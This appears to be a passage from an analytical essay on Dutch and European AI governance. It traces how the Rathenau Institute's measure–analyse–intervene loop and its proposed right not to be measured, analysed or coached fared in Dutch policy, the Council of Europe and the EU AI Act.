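In *De coronapandemie en de noodzaak van waardevol digitaliseren* (2021) ("The coronavirus pandemic and the need for valuable digitalisation"), Van Est and Kool thought that the new attitude had largely not survived the pandemic. They saw a return of "old reflexes", above all the habit of presenting technology as a quick fix for a complicated social problem.

Van Est and Kool's main example is the app that warned people who had been near an infected person. In early April 2020 the cabinet presented it as an important step out of the crisis, or at least out of the lockdown. According to van Est and Kool, the developers at first considered technology, privacy and security but neglected the wider social, legal and democratic questions. After much criticism, the health ministry reorganised the work and gave these questions more attention. Doubts remained about whether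 there were enough tests for the warnings to be useful, and whether extra protective equipment or intensive care staff would have done more good.

In the loop's terms, the app measured which phones had been close together, worked out which contacts were risky, and intervened by sending a warning. The early discussion dealt mostly with whether the measuring was safe. But even an app that protected privacy perfectly could fail at the intervention step, because a warning achieves little if the person who receives it cannot get a test.

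Van Est and Kool write that the app never fulfilled its promise, though they don't estimate how many infections it prevented. Their evidence is better on how the government made its decisions than on what the app achieved. They point out that European governments failed to secure binding terms from Google and Apple, on whose systems the apps depended. The lack of such terms mattered in Britain, where, as Kool and colleagues recount, the two companies temporarily blocked the government's app.

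### A loop or a power grid?

The Scientific Council for Government Policy (WRR), which advises the Dutch government on long-term questions, published its report on AI and public values in 2021. It uses the coronavirus app as an example of the same reflex, but it has a different picture of AI. For the council, AI is a "system technology" like electricity or the internal combustion engine, which spreads everywhere, keeps improving and leads to inventions in other fields. From the history of such technologies the WRR derives five tasks:

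- replacing myths about AI with realistic knowledge;
- adapting the technical and social surroundings so that AI works well;
- involving citizens and civil society;
- regulating the technology and its wider effects;
- deciding on the country's international position.

The WRR declines to list the values at stake because it expects AI's effects to be as unpredictable as the car's. When the car was new, nobody could have foreseen the need for seat belts, airbags and driving tests. This is a fair objection to any fixed list, including the institute's seven values. But an incomplete list can still be useful, for example to a school that has to choose software this year and needs questions to ask the supplier.

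The comparison with electricity draws attention to what AI depends on outside the loop. Just as cars needed roads and petrol stations, AI needs chips, networks and data, many of them controlled by a few companies. The WRR therefore recommends changes to competition law, government control over essential digital facilities, and investment in fields where the Netherlands is strong, such as agriculture. It also considers missed benefits a real loss, and feared that officials were becoming too wary of algorithms after the SyRI case and a scandal over the tax authorities' handling of childcare allowances.

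The electricity comparison leaves out the measuring of people, which is where the loop starts, so the WRR has to bring in surveillance as a separate subject. It calls forcefully for the growth of mass surveillance to stop. Its definition of AI, borrowed from the European Commission's expert group, describes systems that act "to achieve specific goals", whereas the institute's three stages do not include goals.

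The loop is better for judging one street, while the WRR's comparison with electricity is better for planning a country's policy. On Stratumseind, the Eindhoven nightlife street with the smart cameras, researchers also varied the colour and brightness of the street lamps to see whether they could influence visitors' mood and attention. A council thinking in terms of the loop would ask what the sensors record, how the software interprets it, and whether visitors know what the lamps are for. A sensible council would also follow the WRR and ask whether the city depends on one supplier, whether its staff understand the system, and what other cities can learn from it.

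### Supervising algorithms

The Dutch cabinet (2022) adopted the term "system technology" in its reply to the council on 7 October 2022. It announced that government organisations would have to enter at least their high-risk algorithms in a public register, and that a supervisor for algorithms would be set up during 2023. It expected most rules for AI to come from Europe.

Amsterdam already had such a register. According to the WRR, residents could look up the algorithms used for parking enforcement, crowd monitoring and action against illegal subletting, and see which data the city had used and how officials handled the output. The WRR warned that a register adds little unless people discuss what is in it and officials respond to problems. This seems right, because a register only makes algorithms public, and someone still needs the power to stop a bad one.

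The new supervisor began in January 2023 as a coordinating department within the data protection authority, while other supervisors remained responsible for their own sectors. The Netherlands thus added supervision of analysing and intervening to a body it had built to supervise measuring. This was practical because the authority already had staff and some relevant powers. The risk is that it will notice an algorithm's misuse of personal data more readily than problems with a police patrol forecast that uses no names.

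### How much was the institute's doing?

Dutch policy moved in the direction the institute wanted, but that alone does not prove that the institute influenced it. The best-documented effect is the working group, which the institute proposed and Ollongren accepted in a direct reply. The institute's influence on the data protection authority's larger budget is more doubtful, because Ollongren presented the increase as a continuation of earlier measures and the GDPR was about to give the authority more work anyway.

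The record in parliament is also mixed. The temporary committee commissioned one of its three background studies from the institute, on how other parliaments handle digitalisation. The Tweede Kamer report credits *Urgent Upgrade* in a footnote for its division of life into physical, biological and socio-cultural domains. The report also describes AI as a system that perceives, analyses, acts and can learn, which resembles the loop, but it does not credit *Urgent Upgrade* for that description. Many people describe AI that way, so the similarity shows only that the two agree.

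The most favourable verdict comes from *Evaluatie Rathenau Instituut 2017-2022* (2023), by the Evaluatiecommissie Rathenau Instituut, an outside panel that the education ministry appointed. The panel called *Urgent Upgrade* an important basis for the 2018 national digitalisation strategy, but did not trace which parts of the strategy came from it. The panel attributed the claim that the institute helped make "public values" a central term in the debate to the institute itself.

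The panel was independent but had ties to its subject. One of its five members, Buitenweg, had chaired the temporary committee. The panel also drew on a survey that the institute had commissioned from Berenschot, the consultancy that supported the panel's work. The panel also interviewed outsiders itself, so its verdict is still useful evidence, but these ties are a reason to give more weight to the footnote and the minister's letter.

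Ollongren's letter discussed public values throughout and never mentioned the loop, which suggests that public values was the more influential of the two ideas. It was still somewhat vague, however, and the Evaluatiecommissie Rathenau Instituut advised the institute to define "public values" more clearly.

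## The proposed right not to be measured, analysed or coached in European policy

Before Ollongren replied, Van Est and Gerritsen had already proposed a human right whose wording follows the three stages of the loop. They did so in *Human rights in the robot age*, which they wrote with Linda Kool's help for the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe. The Council, which is separate from the European Union, drew up the European Convention on Human Rights. Its Assembly is made up of members of national parliaments and can make recommendations to governments but cannot pass laws.

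The Assembly had done something similar in 1991, when it advised the Council to prepare a convention on bioethics. That led to the Oviedo Convention of 1997, a treaty on human rights in biology and medicine. In June 2015 members tabled a motion for a debate on newer technologies, and in September Jean-Yves Le Déaut, a French member, became the rapporteur. His committee asked the institute for a background report, and van Est presented the institute's work to the committee in December 2016.

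The human rights debate had mostly concerned technology inside the body, so van Est and Gerritsen studied technology that stays outside it but still affects how people think and behave. They examined six kinds: self-driving cars, care robots, e-coaches, AI that sorts people into groups, AI in courts, and virtual and augmented reality. They proposed a right not to be measured, analysed or coached, in which each verb corresponds to one stage of the loop.

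The proposed right only loosely matches the last stage of the loop, because "coached" is narrower than "intervened". A bank that refuses someone a loan because of a profile intervenes in that person's life without coaching them, so the right would apply to the profile but not to the refusal.

### The e-coach

An e-coach is a digital service that tracks a person and advises or prompts them to change their behaviour. Suppose a woman wears a bracelet that records her sleep. The software finds that she sleeps six and a half hours on weekdays and goes to bed latest on Sundays. It starts sending her a bedtime reminder at half past ten on Sunday evenings, and the next morning's record shows whether she went to bed earlier.

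She might want to refuse only part of this. She could use the bracelet as a diary that measures her but gives no advice. She could let it advise her on sleep but object if the company also searched her data for signs of depression. The "or" in the proposed right matters because an all-or-nothing product does not let her make these choices.

Van Est and Gerritsen think an e-coach can increase its user's autonomy, for example by helping someone who wants to exercise do so. They are concerned about the other parties involved. The developer decides what advice to give and may use the data commercially. In 2016 the Norwegian Consumer Council complained about Runkeeper, a fitness app with 33 million registered users, claiming that it tracked people and sent data to third parties even when they were not using it. Employers may also press their staff to wear a device.

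The institute wanted developers to disclose their methods of persuasion and how they make money, and it proposed a seal of approval for good e-coaches. These measures would help people who choose their own coach, but would do little for employees whose managers choose one for them. A right to refuse would be most useful at work, because an employee may be unable to take off a bracelet without risking her job.

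### The argument for a new right

Van Est and Gerritsen base the proposed right on the "right to be let alone", which the American lawyers Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis advocated in 1890. They also connect it to respect for private life, which Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects. They restrict the proposed right to *electronic* measuring, analysing and coaching, so a shop assistant could still size up a customer.

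Van Est and Gerritsen mainly argue that each decision about tracking may be reasonable, but together these decisions leave people with very little privacy or anonymity. Politicians discuss each new form of tracking separately, in "mini debates" that security or economic interests usually win. When Dutch consumers worried about shops that followed their phones through Wi-Fi signals, two members of the government replied that people could switch their phones off. In the United States, researchers at Georgetown University found that half of all adults were in a police face-recognition database.

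This is a good reason to look at surveillance as a whole, but it does not show that a new right would help. Courts would probably weigh that right against security case by case, as they already do with privacy. Article 8 permits interference for purposes such as national security, public safety and the country's economic well-being. In response, Van Est and Gerritsen want a default for digital technology similar to that in the Oviedo Convention, which puts the individual's interests before the sole interest of society or science and lets the general interest prevail only under strict conditions.

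The Rathenau Instituut does not present the right as absolute, and it acknowledges that governments need information, such as census data, to make policy. Its formal recommendation, that the Council of Europe "could clarify" how far the existing right to privacy already implies this one, is more cautious than the phrase "novel human right" suggests.

Van Est and Gerritsen also propose a right to meaningful human contact, which they link to respect for family life. The phrase adapts "meaningful human control", which scientists had demanded for autonomous weapons. Van Est and Gerritsen cite research on the harm of solitary confinement, and researchers who doubt that a care robot can make up for missing human company. But they also report several studies in which Paro, a robot seal, seemed to improve the mood of nursing home residents and the bonds between them.

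The right to meaningful human contact does not correspond to any step in the cybernetic loop. A care robot that neither measures nor persuades an old man could still leave him alone all day if it replaces the nurse's visits.

### What the Assembly and the ministers did

Le Déaut's report (2017), the opinion by Cilevičs (2017) for the legal affairs committee, the recommendation of the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe (2017) and the reply of the Committee of Ministers of the Council of Europe (2017) share the title *Technological convergence, artificial intelligence and human rights*.

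The institute's influence is clear in the first of these documents. Le Déaut thanks van Est and Gerritsen, and one heading in his report is "Right to refuse to be measured, analysed or coached". On 28 April 2017 the Assembly unanimously adopted Recommendation 2102, which included the idea in different words. It proposed guidelines on recognising new rights, including the ability to refuse profiling, location tracking, and manipulation or influence by a "coach".

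The change from "measured" to location tracking makes the right much narrower. Under the Assembly's wording, the wearer of a bracelet that records only a pulse could not object until somebody used the data to profile or influence her. The last part became broader, because it now included manipulation. The Assembly also limited the choice of human contact to the care of elderly and disabled people. Cilevičs went further, suggesting that if robots replaced human contact completely, Article 3 of the European Convention, which forbids inhuman treatment, might be at stake.

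Van Est and Gerritsen's main recommendation was a new convention on human rights in the robot age, modelled on the Oviedo Convention. The Assembly did not ask for one, but its recommendation included other ideas from their report, such as common standards for courts that use AI and a demand that persuasive software respect its users' dignity.

The Committee of Ministers, which represents the member governments, replied in October 2017. It broadly agreed with the recommendation, but on the new rights it wrote only that it had "noted the various proposals" and that existing work would address some of them. It asked its Steering Committee for Human Rights to consider the Assembly's concerns in a 2018 review of older people's rights. The Steering Committee for Human Rights (2017) had already offered to do so in *CDDH comments on the Parliamentary Assembly Recommendation 2102(2017)*.

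For most of the rest, the ministers pointed to the modernisation of Convention 108, the Council's 1981 data protection treaty. The draft gave people a right to have their views considered before a fully automated decision significantly affected them, and a right to learn the reasoning behind the processing. Le Déaut had described both rights as part of the draft before the Assembly voted, so they did not result from the recommendation. They apply late in the loop, where an analysis leads to a decision, and do not let anyone refuse to be measured.

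The proposal appeared again in a statement on AI by the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies (2018), which advises the European Commission. The group wrote that "consideration may be given" to a debate about two new rights: a right to meaningful human contact and a right not to be profiled, measured, analysed, coached or nudged. Its wording is so close to the institute's that the institute's report is probably the source, though the group did not credit it there.

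| Text | Measuring | Analysing | Intervening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van Est and Gerritsen | Measured | Analysed | Coached |
| Parliamentary Assembly | Location tracking | Profiling | Manipulation, or influence by a "coach" |
| European Group on Ethics | Measured | Profiled, analysed | Coached, nudged |

The Council of Europe concluded a convention on AI in May 2024, but it included neither right. The legal scholar Yuval Shany explains in *A Right to a Human-to-Human Interaction* that the convention draws on established principles such as dignity, autonomy, transparency and data privacy. Article 4 requires governments to keep AI consistent with their existing human rights obligations. Shany thinks a right to human interaction could still grow out of newer rules that let people contest automated decisions or require that they be told when they are dealing with an AI system, but that it does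 not yet have the broad political support it would need.

### Does existing law already cover it?

The ministers' answer implies that a new right may be unnecessary, and Ollongren took a similar view in the Netherlands. Two Dutch cases support this view. In 2016 the Data Protection Authority decided that employers could not use wearables to see their employees' health data, such as how they slept. It had also imposed penalty payments on a company that could not show that its Wi-Fi tracking in public spaces was necessary. Existing law thus dealt with both the e-coach at work, which is the strongest case for the new right, and one of van Est and Gerritsen's own examples of tracking.

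Van Est and Gerritsen reply that data protection law generally does not apply when nobody can identify the person. A website can show two versions of a page to thousands of anonymous visitors, find out which one keeps them there longer, and show that version to everyone. This is a complete loop, and it may involve no personal data. They also argue that an organisation can follow every data protection rule and still interfere with someone's private life.

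Their best example concerns the last stage. In 2012 Facebook and researchers at Cornell University altered the news feeds of almost 700,000 users to see whether this would change their emotions, without asking for the informed consent that psychologists' ethical codes normally require. Van Est and Gerritsen see no reason why people should have less protection because the experimenter is a company. Their argument is convincing even though experiments on AI persuasion suggest that covert influence can be weak, because people may reasonably object to an experiment on their emotions even if it fails.

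The objection is therefore strong for measuring and much weaker for coaching. Article 8 may well protect people against covert influence, since the European Court of Human Rights reads it broadly enough to include autonomy and personal development. But a user who suspects an app of steering her would have to rely on a very general right in court. A clear statement that privacy includes freedom from hidden coaching would help her, whether or not it was called a new right.

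### Refusing in a street full of sensors

Even if everyone accepted the right, it would be hard to exercise. Someone who walks down a shopping street may pass dozens of cameras and Wi-Fi sensors without knowing who owns them, so she cannot refuse each one. A central list of people who object would not solve this, because a system would have to measure her to check whether she was on it. A Wi-Fi sensor would have to read her phone's identifier, and a camera would have to recognise her face.

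The Assembly's wording makes this problem worse. An "ability to refuse" leaves it to people in the street to object, much like the advice to switch off the phone. Van Est and Gerritsen's original phrase, a right *not to be* measured, can instead place a duty on whoever installs the sensor. The Wi-Fi case shows how this could work, because the company had to justify the tracking and passers-by did not have to object.

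Cities could still use some sensors under such a duty. A city could check how crowded a square is by counting people with a beam of light, which cannot tell one person from another. This would still literally measure people, so the right needs a narrower meaning of "measured" than its wording suggests. A sensible version would cover data that can single someone out or help to steer them.

### The AI Act beside the loop

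The EU's AI Act of 2024 protects people mainly through duties and bans, which apply whether or not anyone objects. Article 3 essentially defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce outputs, such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions, that can influence physical or virtual surroundings. Input, inference and influence correspond roughly to measuring, analysing and intervening. Melanie Peters had given the Commission's expert group a similar description of AI, but the resemblance is not evidence that the definition came from her.

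The Act's definition of an AI system differs from the institute's three stages in two ways. It mentions the system's explicit or implicit objectives, which the stages leave out, and it does not require the system to observe the effect of its output. Software that ranks job applicants once and receives no data on how they performed can therefore be an AI system under the Act, even though it does not close the loop. A simple thermostat closes the loop but is not an AI system, because it follows a fixed rule and makes no inferences.

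The European Commission's *AI Act*, an official guide to the law, lists nine banned practices. Eight of the bans have applied since February 2025.

| Stage | Banned practice |
|---|---|
| Measuring | Untargeted scraping of the internet or camera footage to build face-recognition databases |
| Measuring and analysing | Emotion recognition at work and in education; real-time remote biometric identification by police in public spaces |
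| Analysing | Predicting whether a person will commit a crime from profiling alone; biometric sorting to deduce certain protected characteristics |
| Analysing and intervening | Social scoring |
| Intervening | Harmful manipulation and deception; harmful exploitation of people's vulnerabilities |
| None | Generating sexual images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material |

The last ban was added when the EU amended the Act in June 2026. The changes keep the law's main provisions, according to *AI Act* (2026), the European Parliament's press release on its vote. ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation* notes that they delay some other requirements. Jarovsky (2026) reports in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* that the new ban took effect on 2 December 2026, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The ban does not fit naturally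 into the loop, because someone can make a fake nude picture without measuring the victim's behaviour or trying to steer it.

Sorting the other eight bans by stage is a comparison made after the fact. Legislators could have arrived at the same bans in response to scandals, without any theory of a loop. The comparison still shows that the Act covers every stage, whereas the institute found in 2017 that Dutch law was strongest on measuring.

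But the bans are narrow. An employer may not use a bracelet to infer from a worker's pulse that he is angry, except for medical or safety reasons, but the Act does not ban a bracelet that only counts his steps. The ban on crime prediction covers forecasts about individuals, so it would not have stopped the Dutch police from forecasting burglaries by place. In a few situations, such as a search for a missing person, police may also identify people in public in real time.

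The gap between the AI Act and the proposed right is widest at the last stage, coaching. The Act bans manipulation only if it significantly distorts people's behaviour and causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm. A bedtime reminder and a household's red energy lamp are both far below that threshold. Under the institute's proposal, the household could refuse the lamp without proving that it caused harm.
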